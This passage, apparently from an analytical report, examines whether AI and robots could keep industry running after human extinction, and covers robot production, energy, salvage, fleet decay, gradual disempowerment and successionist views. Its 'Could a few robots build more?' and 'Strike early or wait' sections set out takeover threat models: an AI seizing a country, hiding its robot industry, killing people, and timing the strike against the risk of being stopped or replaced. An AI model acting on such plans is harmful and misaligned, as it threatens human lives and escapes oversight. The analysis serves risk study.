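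The need for factories and parts would probably slow the growth in robot numbers. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about twenty times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory, about 40,000 people to build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The car industry already operates on a larger scale.

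The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but push weakly, and a reducer turns this into the slow, strong movement that a knee needs. One of the main types is the planetary reducer. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, and a basic humanoid uses six, so there would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. A second type has the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four in each robot. If humanoid production doubled every six months, it would reach this limit in about two and a half years.

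Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips and don't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could rise ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand were high enough, which would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, so the hands that Cotra and Lee discussed, besides being hard to design, could slow production.

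Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, after a shock at the end of 2027. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer production expands aggressively, and think anything above 15 million would require unusually good luck. In AI 2027, production reaches a million robots a month two years earlier, though with a superintelligence in charge.

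Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots building robots and assume that ordinary people manage the factories. They expect robots building robots to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Their estimate therefore describes how large the first generation of robots might be, while Binder's describes how fast that generation could multiply. Binder finds his early robot numbers broadly similar to Epoch's, although he counts all robots in existence and Epoch counts one year's production.

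### When robots become the main producers

Many forecasts of robot numbers assume that people will go on making the robots. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, show how much depends on this. They model production by human-run industry separately from production by the robots themselves. The robots' own production sustains growth only if

(r / d) × e^(K × a) > 1

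Here r is the number of new robots each robot adds per year, d is the fraction that retire each year, and a is the size of the fleet. K measures how each robot's productivity changes as the fleet grows. If K is zero, this becomes the usual condition that robots must more than replace themselves.

The baseline uses market forecasts that rise from 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to a billion in 2050. If human-run production continues on the same curve, robots still don't outnumber people in 2100, when there are about 4 billion robots and roughly 10 billion people. If robots' own production adds 4% a year from 2050, with K at zero, they outnumber people around 2090. To outnumber people by 2050, robots would have to start building robots in 2035 and add more than 20% a year.

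Even that rate, which Zaccone and colleagues call a deliberately extreme test, is far below the roughly 59% that Binder calculates after accounting for costs and delays. The two results are compatible. No data exist on robots reproducing, so Zaccone and colleagues chose their percentages to see what would follow. Binder derived his from the equipment and materials that industries use, assuming that robots can do all the work.

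### Energy, materials and chips

Energy is the most serious physical constraint in Binder's analysis. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would wreck the climate. He argues that industry could switch to nuclear power or to solar panels with batteries, though the doubling time would then be closer to two years than one. One reader objected that the four hours of battery storage in his solar estimate is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Solar panels also take time to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If that takes one year, a purely solar economy could not double in less than about eight months, even if it used all its electricity to make more panels.

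Metals are less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases have little effect on overall growth. Declining ore quality matters most for copper. Average ore now contains about 0.5% copper, down from about 2% in 1900. In an economy ten times as large, each ton of copper would require about three times as much mining equipment. Industry could then replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant. Aluminium motors are about 30% larger but work well enough for most purposes.

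Chip production is harder to expand quickly. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the most advanced chip factories might be the main obstacle to doubling every year. Binder answered that they are a small share of total equipment and that building more of them at once could make up for long construction times, but said he had not studied the question in detail. His tables measure industries in dollars and assume that each can expand by building more of what it already has. That assumption is reasonable for steel mills but less so for ASML's lithography machines, and a shortage of those machines would matter however small their share of total equipment.

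### Permits and slow tests

Governments could also refuse permission for the factories. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the expansion but doubts that it could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state could take the business, and a country that allowed them would soon be much richer and better armed than one that did not. This is a good argument that restraint would be difficult, but not that governments would fail to agree on it. A reader who reposted an interview with Binder, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. After human extinction, no government would be left to restrict the machines, though earlier refusals would have left them with fewer factories to start from.

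Physical tests may be harder to speed up than permits. An AI can design a new gearbox in minutes, but somebody still has to build it and run it until it breaks. Davidson and Hadshar expect some technologies to be delayed until industry has built the equipment for experiments. Binder replies that his one-year estimate needs no new research because it uses methods that already work. But he also assumes that engineers have finished developing the AI and robots that replace human workers, and developing them involves a great deal of testing. Going from yearly doublings to weekly ones would require much more testing.

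Some production steps are slow even when the design is finished. Concrete takes time to harden, and a new chip factory needs months of adjustment before most of its chips work. Binder's third part includes such delays in a simple formula:

g = c × e^(−g × T)

In this formula, c is the growth rate without any delay, T is the delay in years before new equipment starts working, and g is the growth rate with the delay. If c is 1 and the delay is half a year, g is about 0.7. Making the equipment four times as productive raises g to about 1.7, less than two and a half times as high. Further gains in productivity therefore raise growth less and less unless the delay also gets shorter.

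Finally, some tasks might be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. He expects that by then AI would probably have learned to do those as well. His argument holds only while people are alive to do the remaining tasks.

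## Whether robots left behind could be put to new use

If people died before robots could do the tasks that still needed people, AI systems would have to manage with the robots, spare parts and solar panels that already existed. Most power stations would soon stop, so only machines with their own power supply would keep running. The AI systems would have to repair those machines, and eventually build more, before too many of them broke down.

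### The robots people would leave behind

About 5 million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 59% of that year's new robots, so an AI collecting parts would find a large supply in one country.

Most of these robots are arms that weld, lift, paint or assemble. An AI might be able to hack a welding arm's controller, but giving the arm a new job would be much harder. The arm usually weighs hundreds of kilograms, is bolted to the floor, reaches two or three metres and has a welding gun at the end. It follows a programmed path, while conveyors and clamps position each car body precisely. To repair pumps, it would need a different tool, a new program, and something to bring it the pumps and hold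 them in position. AI could write the program, but the rest of the work would require machines that can move around and handle objects.

Many robots can move around. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that companies sold almost 250,000 robots for professional services in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Many of the others guide visitors or clean floors. Consumers bought another 34.2 million robots, mostly for housework. But a robot vacuum cleaner can't pick up a screwdriver, and most of the transport robots have no hands.

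Humanoids come closest to a machine that could take over any human job. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of humanoid production that year, probably in part because the federation counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres. Many of the humanoids sold that year did no productive work, the federation's secretary general said in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to collect training data for AI. Carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double figures.

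Current humanoids also depend heavily on people. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026) writes that their batteries last minutes rather than hours, that they can't recharge themselves and that they need help to get up after a fall. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992 and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His list is a little too harsh, since the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid changing its own battery in 2025, although somebody had prepared the charging station and the spare battery.

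Simpler robots can last for years if people look after them. A Sawyer, a one-armed factory robot from one of Brooks's earlier companies, had run for 35,236 hours when its owners shut it down in late 2025. The company stopped delivering these robots in 2018, so those hours, equal to about four years of nonstop running, were spread over at least seven years.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed, on a small scale, what can happen when robots need more human help than is available. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a person to check the camera images first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting taxis blocked junctions. Waymo began changing the software so that its cars would ask less often, which suggests that some of this dependence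 was a choice. Other kinds of dependence are harder to remove. Waymo also pays people about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which better software can't solve because the cars have no hands.

### Robots that get stuck

The cartoonist Randall Munroe, who once worked on robots at NASA, made the sceptical case more than ten years ago in *Robot Apocalypse*. He imagined every existing machine suddenly attacking people, without any improvement in technology. In his scenario, laboratory robots charge at closed doors and fall over, while those that find an open door get stuck on the rubber strip across the threshold. Most cars are parked, and few can tell where they are going. Factory arms can't reach anyone who steps back, and drones soon run out of fuel and missiles.

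He took nuclear weapons more seriously, because computers could deceive the people who launch them. But machines that tried to replace humanity this way would destroy themselves too, because computers tend to be in the same places as people and the explosions would also produce electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics.

Some of this is out of date. Cars can now drive themselves across a city, and AI agents have broken into a company's servers without anyone telling them to, so a large-scale hijacking of robots is easier to imagine. But factory arms are still bolted down, and drones still need somebody to refuel or recharge them. Munroe's robots also had an easier task than robots left without people. An attack might take days, but rebuilding an industry would take years, and any robot that got stuck in that time would be lost unless another robot could free it.

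### Hands without touch

A robot needs good hands to free another robot that is stuck or to replace its motor. Lee thought robot hands were still far from good enough, while Cotra suspected that better software would fix most of the problem. Brooks made the most detailed argument for Lee's view in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025).

He starts with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed with anaesthetic, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can see and still has feeling in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. No robot hand has anything close to this. Most industrial robots use a pair of parallel fingers or a suction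 cup, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for factory work.

Several humanoid companies hope to solve the problem with data. Tesla and Figure, for example, planned to train their robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks thinks this is the wrong data, because a video doesn't record what the hands feel. He accepts that AI learned to recognise speech and label images from huge collections of examples, but points out that engineers had already worked out how to prepare those examples. Telephone engineers had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

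The success of language models is the best reason to doubt Brooks. Many researchers expected that a machine would need some experience of the world to use language well, but text turned out to be enough. Video might likewise be enough to teach robots to use their hands. But a reader who made this comparison also noted that the internet supplied the text, and there is no equivalent supply of data on dexterity. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she can't do some things other people can do with their hands, such as finding the right object in a bag without looking.

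He doesn't claim the problem is permanent. He accepts that other sensors might help, and objects only to relying on ordinary cameras. In March 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he added in January 2026 that it might improve markedly.

The 2026 evidence so far mostly supports Brooks's pessimism about humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics found that most uses of humanoids were still specialised and often needed a remote human operator. That summer, Brooks (2026) wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home, even in a laboratory. The evidence against him is a number of confident forecasts and rapid growth in humanoid production, though that growth doesn't show that the robots' hands work well.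 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2025 that this was "a few-years-away problem" (quoted in Scientific American). Both men have a commercial interest in their views, since Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

Brooks also marks his own predictions strictly. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. Waymo appears to offer this already, but he doesn't count it as driverless because people still help the cars. His standard is the right one for a world without people, where nobody could help the cars, although for a passenger who only wants to get home it unfairly changes the test.

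Some of his objections would no longer apply after human extinction. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, because a robot twice as tall as today's small ones needs at least eight times as much energy to balance and can badly injure someone if it falls. With no people around, a fall could damage only the robot and its surroundings. Speed would also matter less, because a robot too slow for commercial use, such as one that took an hour to light a match, could still complete the task.

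Dexterity would matter more, because everything the robots had to repair would have been designed for human fingers. If better hands require new research, it could be slow. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A very capable AI might need much less time, but it would have to build and test the new hands using the old ones.

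### Could a few robots build more?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, argued in 2023 that an AI that wanted to rule a world without people would have to build its robots before killing everyone, or it would lose its electricity. Microscopic machines that copied themselves would suit the AI best, because it could make them quickly and in secret. Since many doubt that such machines are possible, Turchin also described a route without them.

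In this version, the AI takes over one country through people it controls. It spends about a year building robots and hidden data centres there, including humanoids to operate equipment designed for people. Then it kills everyone with several diseases at once, nuclear strikes on bunkers and swarms of drones. A year is probably far too short, because Turchin's scenario requires a robot industry comparable in size to the whole world economy. Even a country that already had a quarter of the world's industry, all of it automated, would have to double that industry twice, which would take more than two years at the rate Binder calculates.

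Others questioned whether the robots had to come first. One person suggested that a single robot, a roomful of equipment and a roof covered in solar panels might be enough for a clever AI, because it could salvage everything else from the ruins. The robot would build a crude second robot from car parts, the two would build two more, and the four another four. A sceptic answered that each copy would be less precise and reliable than the robot that made it, and that the work would wear out the original.

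An example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the first robot builds three copies before it breaks down, and each generation builds only 60% as many copies per robot as the one before. The first generation of copies has three robots, the second about five and the third about six. After that, robots build fewer than one copy each on average, and the line dies out after about twenty robots. If the copies were as good as the original, each generation would be three times as large as the last.

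Quality doesn't have to fall, though. Engineers have often made precise tools with less precise ones. In the nineteenth century, they made very flat metal plates by rubbing three rough ones against each other in turn. An AI could also use the machine tools people left behind, so a new part's accuracy would depend more on the lathe than on the robot's hands. Millions of factory arms contain motors, gears and sensors far better than anything in a scrapped car, though an AI would have to redesign its robots around parts of the wrong size. These options make salvage more plausible, but they all require a first generation of robots that can take a machine apart without breaking it.

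Chips are a harder problem than solar panels, which manufacturers design to last 25 to 30 years. One defender of the salvage idea argued that the complexity of today's supply chains is misleading, because companies choose whatever is cheapest on a large scale. Robots with no competitors could choose whatever was simplest. They could, for example, draw circuits with a beam of electrons instead of using ASML's lithography machines. Research laboratories already do this, and it is much slower but uses simpler technology. The robots would still need pure silicon, clean chemicals and vacuum pumps, and their first chips would probably be good enough to control a motor but not to run an advanced AI.

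The AI itself could run on chips from abandoned data centres, as long as it didn't need too many. Some people think controlling a single robot could take 10,000 high-quality chips. With cooling, these would use more than ten megawatts, about as much as the solar panels on 10,000 houses supply on average. Simple movements seem to need far fewer chips, since many robots already run on chips they carry. Planning how to rebuild an industry would take more computing, but one large system could do it for all the robots.

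If there were only one robot, a bad fall would end the attempt. Turchin pointed out that a single factory might hold a thousand robots, and that the odds improve every year as companies make more robots. That many could survive accidents, specialise and repair one another. They still could not make chips until they had rebuilt many other industries, so their chances depend on how long they last.

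### How quickly a fleet wears out

Suppose 10,000 robots survive, somewhat more than the number of full-size humanoids that companies sold in 2025. They last two years on average, nobody builds new ones, and a robot is equally likely to fail in any month, however old it is. The number still working after t years is

N(t) = 10,000 × e^(−t / 2)

About 820 robots are left after five years and 67 after ten. Half the fleet has gone within seventeen months.

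Repair greatly slows the loss of robots. A broken robot usually has only one or two bad parts, so the others can go into other robots. If one scrapped robot supplies enough parts to repair four more, four of every five robots that break down return to work. A robot then lasts ten years on average instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 10. The fleet loses about 10% of its robots in the first year instead of 39%.

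| Years since the last person died | Working robots without repair | Working robots with four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,070 | 9,050 |
| 5 | 820 | 6,070 |
| 10 | 67 | 3,680 |
| 20 | Probably none | 1,350 |

The repaired fleet would have about thirteen breakdowns a day in the first year, few enough for thousands of robots to repair if they had the skill and were close together. If they were scattered across several continents, most would be impossible to collect.

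The third column rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that robots break down for different reasons. If nearly all of them fail because of the same elbow motor, the scrapped ones will have no working elbow motors to salvage. Batteries would be the most likely shared weakness, because they deteriorate even on a shelf, so the spares would fail at about the same time as the ones in use. The second assumption is that an old robot is as reliable as a new one. Machines wear out, so failures would become more frequent as the fleet aged, and a repaired robot would often contain many parts that were about to fail.

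Even so, a few thousand working robots could attempt a good deal in a decade. They could wire up more solar panels, strip factories for motors and perhaps start making simple parts. Making new chips within twenty years would be very difficult if Lee is right that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories without their experts. Learning to make whichever part failed most often would help the robots most, since it would slow their decline and give them more time for everything else.

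### Strike early or wait

An AI planning to kill people would have a strong reason to wait until it no longer needed to salvage the machines they left behind. While it waited, companies would keep building robots, automating factories and training AI to run them, and each would improve the AI's chances of surviving alone.

Waiting also has risks. People might discover the plan, and Turchin expected other nuclear powers to attack a country if they realised an AI had taken it over. While the AI depended on a few data centres, an air strike or a power cut could stop it. Its developers might replace it with a model that had different goals, or a rival AI might catch up and take over other countries first.

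The choice can be put as a calculation. Let s be the chance that the machines would last if the AI struck now, and h the chance that someone stops or replaces the AI during the next year. Waiting a year is better for the AI only if

(1 − h) × s(next year) > s(now)

The next table uses invented chances of survival and compares a low risk of being stopped with a high one.

| Years the AI waits | Chance that the machines last after a strike | Overall chance if h is 20% | Overall chance if h is 60% |
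|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% | 3% |
| 3 | 50% | 26% | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% | 2% |
| 5 | 90% | 29% | 1% |

With a 20% yearly risk, the AI does best to wait four years. With a 60% risk, it does best to wait two or three years, and even then its chance of success is only about 3%. Close monitoring and frequent replacement of models would therefore make success much less likely, but they could also push an AI to act sooner. That is dangerous for people because the table measures only whether the machines last, and a strike after two years could kill everyone even if the machines then failed.

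An AI in that position could instead cooperate with people and get part of what it wanted, or take control and keep human workers. Either might be better than a 3% chance. An early strike makes the most sense for an AI that expects to lose everything if it waits, or that doesn't care whether it survives. An AI might also strike early because it overestimated what its robots could do. A very cautious AI might wait too long because no margin of safety seemed large enough.

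Secrecy matters to this choice because Turchin assumed people would attack a robot industry if they understood its purpose. He conceded that the industry would have to look peaceful, as if it were making ordinary factory robots. One critic thought the AI wouldn't need to hide it, because companies would gladly buy the robots and help with anything the machines couldn't yet do.

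## Replacement without a violent takeover

Companies that buy robots to save money could make human labour unnecessary one purchase at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future this way, even if no AI plots against people or seeks power. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without human labour and consent, but they depend less on people as machines take over the work.

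Butler gave the same reason for predicting that machines would be kind masters. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect both this influence and the influence that comes from being needed to fade. The second kind is easier to overlook because nobody designed it. For example, a government that let its workers fall ill would collect less tax, even if no law required it to run hospitals.

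### Economies, states and cultures

Most people live on what they earn from work. They spend it on food, homes and holidays, so companies produce these things. If AI does the work better and for less, wages fall or disappear, and companies earn more by selling to whoever still has money, including other automated companies. This could happen even if no manager wanted it, because one who kept human staff out of loyalty would lose customers to a competitor who didn't. Managers' own jobs would then come under the same pressure, because a company is slower when people check every decision.

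Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who ignores the public risks strikes, unpaid taxes and troops who refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated state could tax AI companies instead of workers and use machines for policing. Citizens might still vote, but officials would have less to fear from ignoring them.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares such a government to those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil instead of their citizens' work. The paper claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty as a result. This is much closer to the truth for Venezuela than for Saudi Arabia, where citizens pay no tax on their salaries and get free health care. But Saudi Arabia still shows that a government can look after people well without giving them much say. *Position* argues that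 governments should pass the tax early, while they still depend on their citizens.

Culture depends on people in a less obvious way. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, so those that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, once had several thousand members and now have only a handful. If AI systems produced most of the stories, arguments and companionship, a belief could keep spreading even if it left its human followers poor, lonely or childless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises most of the theory but calls this point great.

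### How each loss makes the next one easier

People who lost influence in the economy might try to recover it through politics. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work, because companies that profit from automation could spend some of the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A government that gave in would let those companies grow richer and spend more, while one that resisted might fall behind a rival country that gave in.

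*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how the change could become irreversible. Once AI-run businesses set the pace, people need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove AI from power grids, markets or armies without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over again.

The evidence about individuals is early and limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for cases where it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For example, some users asked it to write emotional messages to people close to them and apparently sent the text unchanged. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. If companies train assistants to please users, the market could reward assistants that are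 more likely to cause it.

The step from such conversations to a whole society is still conjecture. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams do better work but their output poorly reflects their human members' values, important work could drift away from what people want even while people are still credited with it.

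People can depend on a system without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to get it back. A city's residents depend completely on their water company, but they can still replace its managers. They would be disempowered only if replacing the managers changed nothing, or if nobody else could run the pumps.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption in gradual scenarios that AI keeps improving without interruption as it displaces people. Chip factories and data centres need investors, customers and political stability. Mass unemployment could cause a financial crisis or a revolt that stops AI development for years. This makes a smooth decline less likely, although a crisis might also push a frightened government to automate its police.

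### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that extinction could plausibly follow. They argue that people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish, and could not protect that share if they had permanently lost influence. In the economy, they write, machines might outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food and shelter.

Keeping everyone alive takes a large share of the world's output today, but that share might shrink. At $2,000 a year each, supporting eight billion people would cost $16 trillion a year, about 15% of present output. If output doubled six times and the cost stayed the same, the share would fall to less than a quarter of 1%. But the cost might rise as machines bid up the price of land. Survival would then depend, as it would after a violent takeover, on whether anyone who controlled the land reserved some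 of it for people.

Other writers treat the step from losing power to extinction as obvious. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a baseline future in which people voluntarily hand over more and more power, then simply asserts, "It is unlikely that humans survive it for long." That claim needs its own argument, since Saudi citizens, for example, have little political power and are not dying out.

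Horses show how a population can shrink without violence when nobody needs it. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and cars took over their work, and their owners stopped breeding them because feeding them no longer paid. Horses didn't go extinct, because some people liked them. Unlike horses, humans start with property, votes and control over their own reproduction, and the main disagreement is about how long they would keep these advantages.

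### Would ownership protect people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest case that people would stay in control of the economy. People own the companies, land and machines, so when wages vanish, the income goes to human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between billions of copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. Competition doesn't require anyone to give AI property, because an owner could let AI systems run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

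Defenders of the theory answer that people would struggle to own a fair share of an economy changing so fast. An investor can buy a little of every listed company today, but the most valuable new businesses might be private or exist for only a few weeks. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, compares human owners to the landed aristocrats of the industrial revolution. The aristocrats kept their land, but factory owners' wealth grew faster and overtook theirs.

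People could become richer and less powerful at the same time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people own everything at the start, and the economy then doubles every year while their holdings grow by only 60% a year. After ten years they are about 110 times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 11%, and after twenty years it is about 1%. They could live in luxury throughout, provided that the machines and the courts still respected their property.

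The example assumes that something other than people collects the rest. That could happen if AI systems gained the right to own property, or if the AI managers of human-owned companies quietly reinvested profits for purposes the owners hadn't chosen. Shareholders today get paid even though they seldom understand what their companies do, but they rely on auditors, journalists and judges who do. If AI systems took over those jobs as well, ownership would be a good defence only if those systems were trustworthy.

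### Would anyone at the top keep control?

Capital would not help people who own none. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose economic and political power, but it expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to keep theirs. It questions how gradual disempowerment could affect the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies. These leaders are few enough to make agreements with each other, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming. It rates a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers want, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

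They also argue that people would have time to react, because the process is slow and its effects are visible. Meanwhile, millions of AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could work on making AI more trustworthy. The possibility of AI doing this work is a serious difficulty for the theory, which works best if AI stays slightly misaligned for decades, neither aligned enough to help people nor misaligned enough to overthrow them. The argument about time to react is weaker, because people have understood climate change for decades without stopping it. By the time a loss of influence is obvious, the entanglement that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes may also have made it hard to reverse.

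Voting has a similar weakness. Under the theory, voters could tax AI and share out the money, but they would have to do it while officials still needed their support, or build courts and armed forces that would enforce the result afterwards. They would also have to want it, and AI systems would be supplying much of the information they used to decide.

After these objections, the notes try to make the best case for the theory and describe it as more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty companies lead in AI and hundreds of smaller ones adapt their models for customers. People who give AI more freedom get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, including successionism. They decide that an AI's own projects are a good use of resources, even if the AI only makes paperclips. They stop caring about anything more than twenty years away, and they prefer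 AI that doesn't tell them what they are losing. Cautious people become a shrinking minority because they start fewer AI companies.

### An AI representative for everyone

Another proposed remedy is to give each person an AI that acts only for them. It could read contracts, follow politics and negotiate with companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing such delegates, but Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they would not be enough.

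His main point is that companies and states would have AI too. He imagines a world in which individual people hold 60% of the power to act, and companies and states hold 20% each. Today a company relies on human brains, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. He would expect a citizen with a cheap AI to lose an argument against a company's most expensive model. Limiting companies to AI of the same quality would not fully solve the problem, because they could run many more copies and direct them all at one goal, while the AIs of millions of citizens would be working towards different goals. He therefore thinks people also need something like a state whose purpose is to protect their influence.

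A reader of *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* proposed a more organised version, in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI and the AIs debate in a kind of huge parliament. This would deal with the inequality, but only while somebody with power enforced the rules. Another reader replied that AIs representing people with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies would not have all the advantages of organisation. Nobody knows yet which effect is stronger. Kulveit says that his group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of different ability but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

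The same reader suggested that if nearly all AI systems cared about people, dependence might be as harmless as a pet's dependence on its owner. Such care could prevent starvation, but pet owners also decide whether their animals breed. People who lived like pets would be comfortable but still disempowered under any of the definitions above.

### Moravec, Sutton and Page

Some people would welcome the outcome that Kulveit wants to prevent. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early case for it in Mind Children (1988). He expected intelligent machines to grow beyond human limits and explore the universe, and he called them the children of our minds. He thought people would benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away".

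Moravec thought that human minds could survive. He described an operation in which a robot surgeon works through a conscious patient's brain one layer at a time. The surgeon scans each layer, writes a program that does what the layer does, checks the program against the living tissue and then removes the tissue. At the end, the patient's mind runs on a computer. In a later book, Robot (1999), he suggested that people could tax fully automated companies and live on the money as if they had retired. He still thought humanity should step aside once it could no longer contribute.

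His comparison with retirement leaves out a difference. A retired parent stops working because of age and would eventually have died whatever the children did, but humanity has no such natural lifespan. If machines replaced humanity, the number of people would fall because of a choice somebody had made, or because the machines had left people too little to live on.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. He presented this view in a 2023 talk called AI Succession. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his reasoning in four steps: no single authority decides for humanity how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the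 most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He concludes that control will pass to AI or to technologically enhanced people, and he thinks humanity could be proud of producing such successors.

The last step is the least certain. Humans dominate less intelligent animals, but the most intelligent people seldom run countries, because laws, armies and inherited wealth also affect who has power. The first step is also weaker than it looks, since countries have sometimes limited a profitable technology without a world government, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good, just as people reasonably try to postpone death although it is inevitable.

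Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view, though most accounts of it come from other people. In Life 3.0 (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls hearing Page argue with Elon Musk late into the night at a party in California's Napa Valley. By this account, Page called digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution and expected a good outcome if people let digital minds be free. When Musk worried that AI might destroy humanity, Page accused him of being "speciesist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Musk has said he answered that he was pro-human. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013, while The New York Times placed it in 2015.

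Page's accusation is a poor answer to someone who doesn't want billions of people to die, since a person can object to that without believing that machines are inferior. It would be fair against someone who thought a conscious machine's suffering did not matter.

### A gentle apocalypse

In the forum essay *A gentle apocalypse*, people die out without anyone forcing or even asking them to. AI runs the economy and meets everyone's basic needs. People first turn to each other for friendship, art and love, but AI learns to provide these better than other people can. Everyone ends up in a personal paradise and finds it tiresome to deal with other humans, who have needs of their own. Having children no longer seems urgent. People die happily, and the AI carries on with everything it has learned from them.

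The essay describes extinction through falling birth rates as carelessness rather than deliberate suicide. The scenario isn't absurd, because people in many rich countries are already having fewer children, but it would take a long time. If every generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to disappear.

Nearly everyone would also have to take part. The essay mentions that small groups might limit AI in their own communities. Suppose one person in a thousand belonged to such a group, and its numbers doubled each generation. Those eight million people would have eight billion descendants after ten generations, or about 300 years. Humanity would die out only if these groups lost their children to the outside world, lost their land or faced some kind of force, which would make the extinction less gentle.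 One reader also objected that robots able to change nappies might encourage more people to become parents.

The same reader questioned whether the AI would continue human values. An AI can understand in detail what people want but care about something else, just as a fraudster may understand a victim very well. Good behaviour under supervision doesn't prove that an AI shares human values, and it might later use newly invented technology in ways people would have hated. The essay's writer answered that the scenario was meant to be the best possible one, in which people had designed and used AI correctly. That is a legitimate thought experiment, but it leaves out how people would manage to do so, which is the hardest part.

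### Reser's ark

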